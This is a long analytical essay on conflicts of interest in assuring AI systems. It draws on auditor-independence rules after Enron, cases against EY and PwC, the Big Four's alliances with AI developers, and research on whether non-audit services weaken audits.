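The other large firms have similar arrangements. In the table below, the details of Deloitte's alliance and Accenture's OpenAI deal come from TechInformed, and membership of OpenAI's network comes from *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026). Bain's Claude terms come from Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). The figures for PwC and EY are less certain because they come from the business blogs Digital Applied (2026) and Rework (2026).

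| Firm | Developer | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Anthropic | Expanded multi-year alliance, October 2025 |
| EY | Microsoft | Initiative worth more than $1 billion, with Copilot for over 400,000 staff |
| KPMG | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Claude inside its client platform; joint products with Anthropic; joint sales with OpenAI |
| PwC | Anthropic, OpenAI | Claude certification for 30,000 American staff; member of OpenAI's network |
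| Accenture | Anthropic, OpenAI | Joint business group with Anthropic; a promise to train the most OpenAI-certified staff of any partner |
| Bain | Anthropic, OpenAI | Top tier of Anthropic's network, which requires 1,000 certified staff; joint client work |
| BCG and McKinsey | OpenAI | Advisory firms working with OpenAI |

Google has also pledged $750 million to help firms such as McKinsey and Deloitte launch services based on AI agents.

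Some of these ties are more troubling than others. A firm that only uses Claude has good reason to want to know about its faults, while a firm that sells Claude-based products has a reason to play them down, especially if it earns a commission or needs sales to keep its partner status. Working with several developers makes a firm less dependent on any one of them, but the firm still has an interest in clients buying AI.

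Suppose the lender's customer service agent runs on Claude and sometimes reveals one applicant's details to another. An assurer from KPMG could trace the fault to the way the lender set up the agent, which affects one client, or to a weakness in Claude itself, which could alarm every company to which KPMG has sold a Claude-based product. This conflict of interest could make the assurer a little too quick to blame the lender's settings, even if it reports the leak honestly.

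A ban on advising and assessing the same company wouldn't remove this conflict, because the money comes from the developer's other customers. A rule would also have to cover the assurer's ties to the developer. At a minimum, the bank that funds the lender should know that the assurer sells the underlying model, and on what terms.

Accenture's position is more direct, because it will evaluate the developer itself. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to lead evaluations of its models. The work includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

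Nine months earlier, Anthropic and Accenture had formed a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture will therefore evaluate models that it also sells. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the evaluation deal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

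Accenture as a whole would depend little on this money. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would come to about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But it could fund a large share of Faculty's work. Reynolds and Francis described the same gap between a firm and its offices.

One good reason for the arrangement is that evaluators inside the company can watch a model during training and talk to the staff who build it, which outsiders usually can't do. Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will also help. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. It also says that pooled or government funding would be better than Anthropic paying the evaluator, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

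### Changing who chooses and pays

Raji and colleagues had proposed something similar four years earlier. They compared audit schemes in fields such as food labelling, medical devices and nursing homes. In six of the ten third-party schemes, including the audit of company accounts, the audited organisation chose and paid the auditor, while in the other four a regulator did. They argue that if a company picks the auditor, pays it, sets its scope and can ignore the result, the audit may work no better than one the company does itself.

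Their evidence on payment includes a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits. Auditors were more accurate when their fees came from a common pool than when the factories they inspected paid them. On cross-selling, they cite a study of private emissions testing centres, which were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits when they had more opportunities to sell the owners other services. However, another study they cite found that the chance to sell other services had no effect on the quality of independent experts' reports on takeovers.

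For AI, they suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the one Congress created for company auditors after Enron. The board would monitor AI auditors and define what an audit should cover. It could also make auditors rotate, ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline those who break the rules. They treat the ban as one option among several and put more weight on how auditors are chosen and paid.

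Other proposals deal with problems that independence alone can't fix. A national system for reporting harm from algorithms would help regulators choose what to audit, as reports of side effects help drug regulators. The proposals would also give auditors enough access to do the work and narrower questions to answer. For example, an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased.

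In the lender's case, a public body might assign an assurer from an accredited list and pay it from a levy on all lenders. The lender could no longer threaten to take its assurance business elsewhere, which answers the objection that audit fees alone made Andersen dependent on Enron. The lender could still tempt the assurer with a consulting contract, so a ban on the assurer selling it other services would be useful. The scheme would also need a public body that can tell a good AI assurer from a bad one, but Raji and colleagues note that regulators currently lack the capacity to audit algorithms.

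### Separate teams and acceptance checks

Accounting firms usually reply that they can manage conflicts without a ban. They assign advice and assurance to separate teams, and they check for conflicts before accepting a client. PwC's policy, for example, is to try safeguards before refusing work. The profession also argues that accountants already have enough reason to stay independent. The AICPA made this argument in a 1997 white paper, and Reynolds and Francis interpreted their results as supporting it.

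Separate teams do help, because assurers will find it easier to criticise the lender's default test if they didn't design it and don't know the people who did. A firm can also base assurance partners' pay only on the quality of their assurance work. But both teams still belong to a firm that loses money if the client leaves or sues over bad advice. Separation within the firm also does little about its alliances, because a finding that damages sales of Claude hurts the firm whichever team makes it.

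Andersen had acceptance checks, but such checks depend on partners being willing to turn down money. Fourteen of its senior partners met on 5 February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the amounts LJM kept off Enron's balance sheet and Enron's aggressive deals, according to an email that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained. They kept the client, concluding that Andersen seemed to have "the appropriate people and processes in place". They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing its Enron work.

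One bad decision doesn't prove that acceptance checks always fail. Outsiders rarely hear about it when a check works and a firm turns down a client, so the known cases are mostly failures. Firms that want people to trust their checks could publish how many AI assurance jobs they have refused because of a conflict of interest, and how many they have accepted from companies that also buy their advice.

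## What the post-Enron rules forbid, and how far they reach AI work

American law separates advice from assurance, but mainly for the audit of a public company's accounts. A firm that audits such a company can't sell it certain services, though it can sell them to any company it doesn't audit. An opinion on how a company controls its AI isn't an audit of its accounts, so different and mostly looser rules apply, and some assurers don't have to follow any of them.

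### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The main American rules are in the U.S. Congress's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), which became law less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt. It covers companies that have securities registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Under section 201, a firm that audits one of these companies may not also provide it with:

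- bookkeeping and similar work on its accounting records
- design or implementation of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial services
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions or human resources work
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services, or expert services unrelated to the audit

Most of the list is meant to keep auditors from reviewing their own work. Under these rules Andersen couldn't have done Enron's internal audit work, though it could probably still have told Enron that a particular accounting method was acceptable.

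Congress wrote the list long before companies wanted help governing AI, so whether it covers an AI job depends on what the AI does. Suppose the hypothetical lender lists its shares in New York and uses a second model to estimate how much of the money it lends won't be repaid. That estimate goes into its accounts, so its auditor can't build the model. The auditor could build a chatbot that answers customers' questions, if the lender's directors agreed. But the auditor's staff couldn't decide when a new version was ready for release, because that would be a management function.

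Services that aren't on the list need advance approval from the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors. Work that nobody recognised as a non-audit service at the outset doesn't need advance approval if it makes up no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year and the committee approves it before the audit ends. The company must tell investors which non-audit services the committee approved.

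The audit committee also appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, which takes the choice of auditor away from the managers whose accounts are being audited. Committee members can't accept consulting fees from the company. The company still pays the auditor, however, so the auditor still has a financial reason to keep it as a client.

The Act defines non-audit services as every professional service except the audit or review of the company's financial statements. Even an opinion from the lender's auditor on the lender's AI controls would therefore count as a non-audit service, just as consulting would. Such an opinion isn't on the banned list, so the audit committee could approve it.

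Two further rules address auditors' familiarity with their clients. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five years, although the firm can stay. Congress ordered a study of compulsory rotation for whole firms but never required them to rotate. Under the second rule, a one-year cooling-off period, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. The Act extends this to people in equivalent positions, but it doesn't mention chief risk officers or heads of AI.

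To enforce these rules, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. It can add services to the banned list or grant exemptions case by case. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified public accountants, and none may share in an accounting firm's profits. Public companies fund it through a fee based on their market value, so its inspectors don't depend on any one firm for their pay.

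The Act allows a firm to advise one company and audit another. Deloitte and PwC could each design AI governance for a bank that the other audits. Each of the Big Four can sell consulting to the other three's audit clients, so they lose little consulting revenue overall. The rule can be more awkward for the clients. If a multinational bank uses one of the four as its auditor and another to build its financial systems, it has only two left to choose from when it wants a new auditor.

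### How the firms sold their consulting arms and built new ones

Some firms had begun to leave consulting before Congress acted. Consulting revenue at EY's American firm rose from $775 million in 1994 to $2.46 billion in 1999, overtaking audit revenue. EY sold the business to the French company Cap Gemini in May 2000. KPMG floated its American consulting arm, later renamed BearingPoint, on the stock market in 2001, and PwC sold its consulting business to IBM in 2002. Deloitte also planned a separation but dropped it in 2003.

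The firms that had sold their consulting arms soon returned to consulting. As their agreements not to compete with the buyers ran out, they hired consultants again and then bought whole firms. When BearingPoint went bankrupt in 2009, PwC and Deloitte bought large parts of it. Deloitte bought the strategy firm Monitor in 2013, and in 2014 PwC bought Booz & Company and EY bought Parthenon. Sarbanes-Oxley didn't prevent this, since the new consultants could work for any company their firm didn't audit.

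### Stricter rules in Europe and EY's failed split

The European Union adopted its own rules in 2014, and they took effect in 2016. They cover "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Like the American rules, they restrict which services a firm can sell to the clients it audits, but they limit its relationship with each of those clients more tightly.

| | United States | European Union |
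|---|---|---|
| Longest run for a lead audit partner | 5 years | 7 years |
| Longest run for the audit firm | No limit | 10 years, or longer if the country allows it and the company holds a tender |
| Cap on fees for permitted non-audit services | None | 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years |
| Wait before a lead audit partner can take a top job at the client | 1 year | 2 years |

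The EU bans auditors from designing internal controls or risk management procedures for their clients' financial information. The ban also covers the financial year before the audit begins, so a firm can't build a lender's loan-loss controls in the autumn and start auditing the lender in January. It extends to work for the lender's parent and subsidiaries within the EU.

The fee cap limits services that the EU doesn't ban. If the lender paid an average of €2 million a year for its audit, the auditor could sell it at most €1.4 million of other services in a year. Advice on a chatbot and a voluntary opinion on AI controls would both count towards the cap. The cap directly addresses dependence on fees, which the American rules leave to the audit committee's judgement.

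Britain kept much of the EU system after Brexit, but since 2020 its rules have listed the services that auditors of public-interest entities may sell to those clients, instead of listing prohibited services. AI consulting isn't on the list, though assurance over a company's controls can qualify if it is closely linked to the audit.

The FRC also asked the Big Four to separate their British audit practices from the rest of their businesses by June 2024. The firms call this operational separation. Each audit practice has a board with a majority of independent members and keeps its own accounts. Its partners' pay should reflect the audit practice's earnings and not persistently depend on consulting profits.

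An audit partner in that position benefits less personally from keeping a consulting client happy, though the firm still has just as much to lose. Operational separation does not help AI assurance if the firm puts that team outside the audit practice.

EY tried to go much further. In September 2022 its leaders backed Project Everest, a plan to move consulting and much of the tax business into a separate listed company, while the audit firm would have remained a partnership. Their motives were largely commercial, because the new company could sell consulting to EY's audit clients and form alliances with technology companies that EY audited.

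EY abandoned the plan in April 2023 after leaders of its American firm objected. The main dispute was over tax specialists, whom both sides needed because auditors also rely on them to check companies' tax figures. AI assurance would face a similar problem. A firm that sold only assurance would never have to assess its colleagues' AI advice, but it would have to recruit its own data scientists and find enough work to keep them.

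### EY and PeopleSoft

EY had already gotten into trouble over an alliance with PeopleSoft, a business software maker that it audited from 1994 to 1999. During those years, EY's consultants also installed PeopleSoft's products for other companies. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004) found that EY earned about $425 million from those installations over five years and less than $1.7 million from the audits over six. In 1999 the installations brought in about 260 times as much as the audit.

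EY and PeopleSoft also helped each other sell. Over five quarters, PeopleSoft's records linked EY to about 59 software sales, and in 30 of them PeopleSoft rated EY's help four or five out of five. EY's tax group used PeopleSoft's programming tools to build a product for managing staff posted abroad, and agreed to pay PeopleSoft a 15% royalty on each new licence. The product earned little, with only three copies licensed, but it gave the auditor and its client a shared interest in its success.

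Under guidelines that EY never formally adopted, its consultants weren't supposed to market jointly with an audit client, visit groups of prospective customers with one, or use words such as "preferred" or "alliance". The judge found that much of EY's conduct went against these guidelines. EY held no regular training on independence from 1992 to 1999. Its in-house expert approved the software licence after a few phone calls, on the understanding that the terms were standard. The judge found no evidence that anyone had asked him about the consulting.

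The judge ruled that EY had not been independent. EY had to repay its audit fees plus $729,302 in interest and accept an outside monitor. It also couldn't take on new SEC-registered audit clients for six months, which the SEC confirmed in a letter to EY's chief executive, *Regarding the Initial Decision In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004).

Today's AI alliances, such as KPMG's with Anthropic, look a lot like this one. If KPMG audited Anthropic's accounts, the PeopleSoft ruling would be a serious obstacle to their alliance. The ruling doesn't apply when KPMG assesses a company that uses Claude, because the rules concern a firm's ties to the company it audits. So KPMG could give an opinion on the lender's Claude-based chatbot without breaking the rules.

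The case also shows a weakness in rules based on fees. EY's $425 million came from PeopleSoft's customers, so it wouldn't have counted as payment for non-audit services to PeopleSoft. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley's pre-approval rule nor the EU's fee cap would have covered it. Similar rules for AI assurance would not cover what an assurer earns from other companies by selling or installing a developer's models.

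### PwC and an audit client's control software

PwC's case is closer to the work that firms now sell as AI governance. In 2014, PwC helped an audit client design and install governance, risk and compliance software, according to Cooley PubCo (2019), a law firm's blog on public companies. The client used the software to monitor its controls over financial reporting and help judge whether they worked. The SEC treated this as designing a financial information system, which an auditor can't do for an audit client.

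The SEC also charged PwC over 19 projects for 15 audit clients (SEC, 2019). A PCAOB rule requires an auditor to describe a proposed non-audit service to the audit committee in writing, discuss how it might affect independence, and record the discussion. PwC hadn't done this properly, so many of the committees lacked information they needed to judge its independence. The SEC blamed breakdowns in the firm's quality controls.

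PwC settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid more than $7.9 million, including a $3.5 million penalty. The partner responsible, Brandon Sprankle, paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension from practising before the SEC, and could apply for reinstatement after four years. According to the SEC, he knew PwC's policies didn't allow the software project.

Companies now buy similar software to list their AI models, record tests and send new versions for approval. If the lender's list included only chatbots, its auditor might be able to install the software with the audit committee's approval. If the software also monitored controls over the loan-loss model, the auditor would be in much the same position as PwC. Few companies would want two systems just to let their auditor build one, so the auditor should probably stay out of the project.

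The case also weakens the firms' argument that their internal checks make a ban unnecessary. PwC was subject to a ban and had its own policy against this work, and the project went ahead anyway. The penalty may not have been much of a deterrent either, since PwC's global revenue that year was about $42 billion, more than 5,000 times what it paid.

### What governs an opinion on AI

Accountants who give opinions on AI must still be independent. Most of the AICPA's independence rules use the language of financial audits, but they apply to all attestation, as Kelly Mullins of the AICPA explains in *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements*. The AICPA has reworded some of the rules to make this clearer, without changing how they are meant to work. The new wording takes effect on 15 June 2026. It is the first phase of a longer project on attestation of subjects other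 than financial statements, according to the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) in *Professional Standards Spotlight*.

These rules are more flexible than section 201. An accounting firm can advise a company and then give an opinion on it if the firm reduces the threats to its independence to an acceptable level. CalCPA's *Staying Independent While Consulting*, guidance from California's accountancy society, names self-review, advocacy and taking part in management as particular threats. The client's managers must make all the decisions, choose someone competent to oversee the advice, and accept responsibility for the results. The firm must record this agreement in writing.

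So a firm may recommend that the lender's chief risk officer approve each new version of its scoring model, but the lender has to decide whether to adopt the recommendation. That requirement stops the firm from running the lender's AI programme, but it does much less to prevent self-review, because the firm would still be judging its own idea even if the lender's managers had formally accepted it.

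The firm must also be independent during both the attestation work and the period its report covers. If the report covers January to June, and the firm finished its advice the previous October, before agreeing to do the attestation, the advice falls outside both periods. The firm would still have to consider the self-review threat, because the lender would be using a control the firm had recommended. One of the AICPA's changes replaces "period covered by the financial statements" with "period covered by the attest report", which makes the dates easier to work out for an opinion on AI.

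Enforcement is also weaker than for public-company audits. The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies, not opinions on their AI. The AICPA's code relies first on members' "understanding and voluntary actions", then on pressure from peers and the public, and only then on discipline (AICPA, 2026). State boards can also revoke an accountant's licence, but someone has to discover the problem and report it.

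Outside the United States, many countries base their rules on the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which tightened its limits on consulting in *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021). A firm that audits a public-interest entity can't sell it any service that might lead the firm to review its own work in the audit. For other kinds of assurance, including assurance of AI, the firm mostly has to identify and address threats to its independence, though it can't take over management of what it is assessing. The AICPA lets an American firm rely on IESBA's rules for the conduct of foreign firms in its network, so advice from an overseas affiliate may face a different test from advice given at home.

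Bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 face a stricter rule if they are accredited, meaning that a recognised authority has checked their competence and impartiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, bars them from offering management system consulting to anyone, so a body that certifies the lender's AI management system can't help a different lender build one. EY considered and abandoned a similarly broad separation.

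But the ban covers only the certification body's legal entity and any entities it controls. A sister company in the same network may still give advice. EY, for example, has done certification work through a separate company, EY CertifyPoint. If a sister company advised the lender, the usual safeguard is for the certification body to wait at least two years before certifying the lender's system. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so an unaccredited body can sell certificates without following these rules.

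A technology company that tests AI has no general duty of independence unless it is an accounting firm or an accredited certifier. Its contract or a specific law, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or New York City's law on hiring software, may still require independence. Otherwise, the company can build a system, test it and publish a favourable report. For sustainability assurance, however, IESBA wrote independence standards that countries can apply to both accountants and other assurers, and it could do the same for AI.

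### Three tests with the lender

Sarbanes-Oxley bars the listed lender's auditor from designing controls for the lender's loan-loss model. These controls would determine who checks the data, who can change the model's assumptions and who approves the final estimate. The auditor would later have to decide whether that estimate was reasonable, and possibly whether the controls worked. The lender's audit committee can't waive the ban. EU rules would also bar the work.

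The auditor can still criticise the controls. If it finds during the audit that one person can change an assumption without anyone noticing, it should tell the lender and may suggest a second approval. The lender would have to design the fix itself or hire another firm to do it. Detailed criticism can be hard to distinguish from design. Under the AICPA's code (AICPA, 2024), routine discussion is part of an attestation, but accountants should consider whether their involvement has become extensive enough to count as a separate service.

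Suppose an accounting firm that doesn't audit the lender designs its AI governance and then gives an opinion on it. Section 201 doesn't apply because the firm isn't the lender's auditor, but the AICPA's rules bar it from giving the opinion if it made management's decisions or can't reduce the self-review threat enough. If the lender's managers made the decisions and the firm has adequate safeguards, it may be able to give the opinion. The funding bank might reasonably object, but to prevent this it would have to write a stricter condition into its loan agreement.

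The answer would change with the type of assurer. An accredited certification body couldn't have sold the advice at all. A technology company with no accounting licence could sell both the advice and the assurance, as long as it didn't mislead anyone or present its report as an accountant's attestation. The bank could therefore receive three favourable documents about the same AI programme, each from an assurer subject to different rules.

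In the last case, a strategy consultancy designs the lender's AI governance programme and returns a year later to score its maturity. The lender has risen from 2.1 to 3.8 on the consultancy's own five-point scale. No independence rule forbids this, because the score is advice to managers, not assurance for outsiders. The score might even help the managers, since a consultancy that uses the same scale each time can show which parts of the programme have changed.

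A problem arises if the lender shows the score to its bank as independent evidence. The consultancy has graded its own work against its own criteria, and it may hope to sell the lender the work needed to reach 4.5. Laws against misleading statements could apply if either company called the score independent, but they don't require the consultancy to have someone else do the scoring. The bank should ask who wrote the scale, who designed the programme and whether anyone checked the scores.

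### What regulators want to change

In 2026 American regulators proposed loosening several of the post-Enron rules. The SEC wants to exempt more listed companies from needing an auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls, which is a separate requirement from the audit of their accounts. The proposal would raise the exemption's limit from a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) of $700 million to $2 billion, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting.

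About 1,700 more companies, or 27% of public companies, would no longer need the opinion. Accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees, or roughly $235,000 per company, so they have a financial reason to oppose the change. Newly listed companies would be exempt for five years whatever their size, even technology companies worth more than $1 trillion.

If the lender had a public float of $1.5 billion, its auditor would no longer have to give an opinion on the controls around its loan-loss model. The auditor would still audit the model's loan-loss figure in the accounts, and still couldn't design the model. The change would reduce outside checking of AI in financial reporting without letting auditors sell more advice about it. Some exempt companies might buy separate AI assurance instead, but they wouldn't have to.

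The PCAOB has proposed withdrawing some of the quality-control standards it adopted in 2024. One of them would have required the largest auditors of public companies to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC blamed failures in such a system for PwC's violations in the 2019 case. An evaluator from outside PwC might not have caught them, but would have provided an independent check. Journal of Accountancy reported that the PCAOB also has an auditor independence project on its agenda.

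The AICPA is reviewing its independence rules for a different reason. Private equity funds have been buying into accounting firms, but American rules require accountants to own a majority of any firm that does attestation, so the business is usually split in two. Accountants keep the firm that signs the opinions, while investors buy into a sister company that sells tax and consulting services and often supplies the staff for both. In December 2025, the AICPA's ethics committee voted to seek comments on new rules for these structures, according to *Exposure Draft Would Clarify Independence Considerations for Private Equity-Backed Accounting Firms* (2025).

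The responses led the committee to reconsider its draft. In August 2026 it discussed changing its definition of a "network firm" and banning companies from investing in the firm that gives an opinion on them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. A revised version went out for comment on 3 November, O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures*.

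These definitions could matter for AI assurance. Grant Thornton's American firm, which is on Sensiba's list of AIUC-1 auditors, took private equity money in 2024. If a fund owned part of both an accounting firm's consulting company and an AI supplier, the accounting firm might have to give an opinion on a supplier that the fund wanted to sell. A narrow definition of a network could leave that connection outside the rules. Technology companies may also want a say in the review. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member who now works at Oath Verified, thinks the AICPA should hear more from them.

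In August 2026 the AICPA revised its definition of an "attest engagement team" to explicitly exclude outside specialists, according to the Wisconsin Institute of CPAs' *PEEC adopts revised definition of 'attest engagement team'* (2026). If an accounting firm hired an outside data scientist to test the lender's scoring model, the independence rules for team members wouldn't cover that person. The accountant would still have to consider whether the data scientist was competent and objective, including whether they had helped build the model or had a consulting contract with the company that built it.

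## Whether selling advice weakens audits

Sarbanes-Oxley is based on the assumption that an auditor who also sells a client advice will go easier on that client's accounts. Researchers have been able to test this on a large scale since 2001, when American companies began publishing what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Their results conflict. There is better evidence that auditors report more honestly under a system in which the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them. This research all concerns company accounts or pollution, so it applies to AI assurance only by analogy.

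### Companies that buy advice from their auditor

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first batch of fee disclosures. Its sample was 3,074 nonfinancial companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

Outsiders can't see how good an audit was, so Frankel and colleagues looked for signs that managers had adjusted the accounts to reach a profit target. One sign was a profit that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and the other was large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. If the hypothetical lender sets aside $10 million for loans it expects to go bad, its profit falls by $10 million even though it hasn't paid out any cash. Researchers use a statistical model to predict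 a company's normal accruals and call the rest discretionary, because managers may have chosen that amount.

Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services showed more of both signs, while companies that paid more for the audit itself showed less. Companies with higher-than-expected non-audit fees also tended to do worse than their peers on the stock market when they disclosed the fees. The researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors were concerned about audit quality, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

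A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged these findings in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?* Their accruals results differed once they adjusted for each company's performance. They also found no significant link between auditors' fees and whether companies met analysts' forecasts. A fast-growing company may have unusual accruals for legitimate reasons and may also hire many consultants, so without the performance adjustment, the effects of growth can be mistaken for signs of a lenient audit.

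DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings because they frighten lenders, so an auditor who wanted to protect its consulting fees might avoid issuing them. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They think auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than to gain by giving in to clients.

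*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no significant link between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions among manufacturers in financial trouble, but companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive such an opinion. That may be because auditors do more work on struggling companies.

If auditors stay honest because they fear lawsuits, the result carries over poorly to AI assurance, where assurers' liability is largely untested. But among privately owned Norwegian companies, where lawsuits against auditors are rare, auditors who earned high fees were no less likely to issue going-concern warnings or other modified opinions. That suggests lawsuits aren't the only restraint, though Norwegian auditors had detailed accounting rules to apply, which AI assurers mostly lack.

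*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) uses a more direct measure of failure, which is whether a company restated its accounts after finding that the published ones were wrong. It compares companies that restated accounts from 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that didn't, using a breakdown of what each had bought from its auditor.

| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements |
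|---|---|
| Financial information systems design | No significant increase |
| Internal audit | No significant increase |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements |
| Unspecified non-audit services | Some increase |

This result weakens the case for Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on the first two services. It is also mildly reassuring about AI work, because building controls around an AI model is more like systems design than tax advice. But a restatement happens only if someone finds the error and the company corrects it publicly, and no one requires companies to publish corrected accounts of how their AI models treated people.

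### Why the findings conflict

Companies choose how much advice to buy, and researchers can't observe all their reasons. A company with messy accounts may need more advice and also make more errors, which would make the advice look harmful. A careful company may buy extra advice and make fewer errors, which would make the advice look useful.

*Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?* (Lisic, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which the economist Clive Lennox partly avoided this problem by using an outside shock that changed how much tax work companies bought from their auditors. He found no change in misstatements or going-concern opinions. His design is stronger than comparing companies that chose for themselves how much advice to buy, but it covers only tax work, which appears to be the least harmful kind of advice.

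The choice of measure can also change the answer. David Larcker's research looked at accruals too, using more than 5,000 company-years from 2000 and 2001, but compared each client's fees with the accounting firm's total revenue. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* reports that accounting firms that depended heavily on a client were more careful with its accounts. Frankel and colleagues had used fees from the same period and reached a much more negative conclusion.

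Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, reviewed 124 studies published from 1985 to 2022 and found no clear proof that non-audit services reduce the actual quality of audits. Of the 14 studies they list on qualified opinions, six found signs of lower quality where non-audit fees were higher, six found no significant link, one found a weak link with higher quality, and one found different results for different services.

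Qualified opinions are a poor measure of audit quality, because a clean opinion is the right one when the accounts are correct. Quick and colleagues point out that a consultant may have fixed a problem before the audit began. AI assurance has the same difficulty. If the adviser repairs the lender's approval process in December and the assurer finds nothing wrong from January to June, the clean report may reflect good advice, a lenient assurer, or both.

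A study can also find no link because its measure is too crude to detect one, a possibility that *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises. Going-concern opinions are rare and apply only to companies that may not survive. An auditor might warn about every failing client and still let a healthy one slightly overstate its profits.

Finally, selling advice to a client may help auditors find errors in its accounts but also give them a reason not to report what they find. Researchers usually measure the net effect, which could average close to zero even if advice improves some audits and weakens others.

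The evidence on perceived audit quality is more consistent. Quick and colleagues found that most studies link non-audit fees with lower perceived quality. In *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?* (2006), Jere Francis concluded that 40 years of research had produced "no smoking gun" connecting these services with audit failures. But he also cited evidence that share prices were significantly lower at companies that paid their auditors large non-audit fees.

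Damage to the appearance of independence could matter more for AI assurance than for company accounts. A lender might buy an opinion on its AI model mainly to persuade its bank, which has few other ways to check the model. If the bank discounts any opinion from the lender's own adviser, the lender has wasted its money even if the opinion is honest.

### Effects across a whole firm

A ban on selling advice to an audit client wouldn't help if consulting changed the culture of the whole firm. Auditors might start to think their job is to please managers, or the firm might move its best people into consulting. Accounting firms reply that their consultants improve audits by working on them as specialists.

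Lisic and colleagues tested these claims with data on 46,864 company-years from 2000 to 2013. They measured the share of each accounting firm's American revenue that came from consulting and compared it with how often the firm's audit clients later had to correct their published accounts.

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, firms that earned more from consulting had clients with more misstatements. An increase of 33 percentage points in the consulting share went with 48% higher odds of a misstatement. From the average rate of 15% in those years, that would be a rise to about 21%. After the Act, an increase of 28 points in the consulting share went with less than a 1% change in the odds, and the link was no longer statistically significant. Investors' reactions to earnings announcements followed the same pattern.

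This is probably because the consultants had new customers. Consulting and similar services fell from about 26% of what audit clients paid their auditors before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 1.4% afterwards. But Congress created the PCAOB and its inspections at the same time, so the ban may not be the only cause.

Some of the problem remained at individual clients after the Act. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for advice and other permitted services were more likely to misstate their accounts, and investors responded less to their earnings. The link could reflect the kind of company that buys such advice rather than an effect on the audit. Still, it is a reason to be careful about letting AI assurers sell even permitted advice to the companies they assess.

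The results after the Act are encouraging for firms that want to sell AI advice to one company and assurance to another, but they may be out of date. Consulting brought in an average of 20% of revenue in the post-Act sample. At PwC, EY and KPMG, consulting, strategy and deals now bring in more than 40% of global revenue, although the categories don't match exactly. The study also predates the firms' alliances with AI developers.

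Erik Beardsley, Andy Imdieke and Tom Omer found in *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* (2021) that audit quality was lower at local offices that put more emphasis on selling other services to their audit clients. They used ten years of data and judged audits by later restatements, according to Gies College of Business (2022). The result held even for clients that bought very few of those services, which suggests that the auditors were distracted.

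So the lender could buy no advice from its auditor and still get a worse audit because the office was busy selling advice to its other audit clients. A ban covering every audit client would remove this distraction, but letting each company approve its own purchases would not, because the lender's audit committee can't veto what other clients buy. The study doesn't show whether advice sold to companies that the office doesn't audit is equally distracting.

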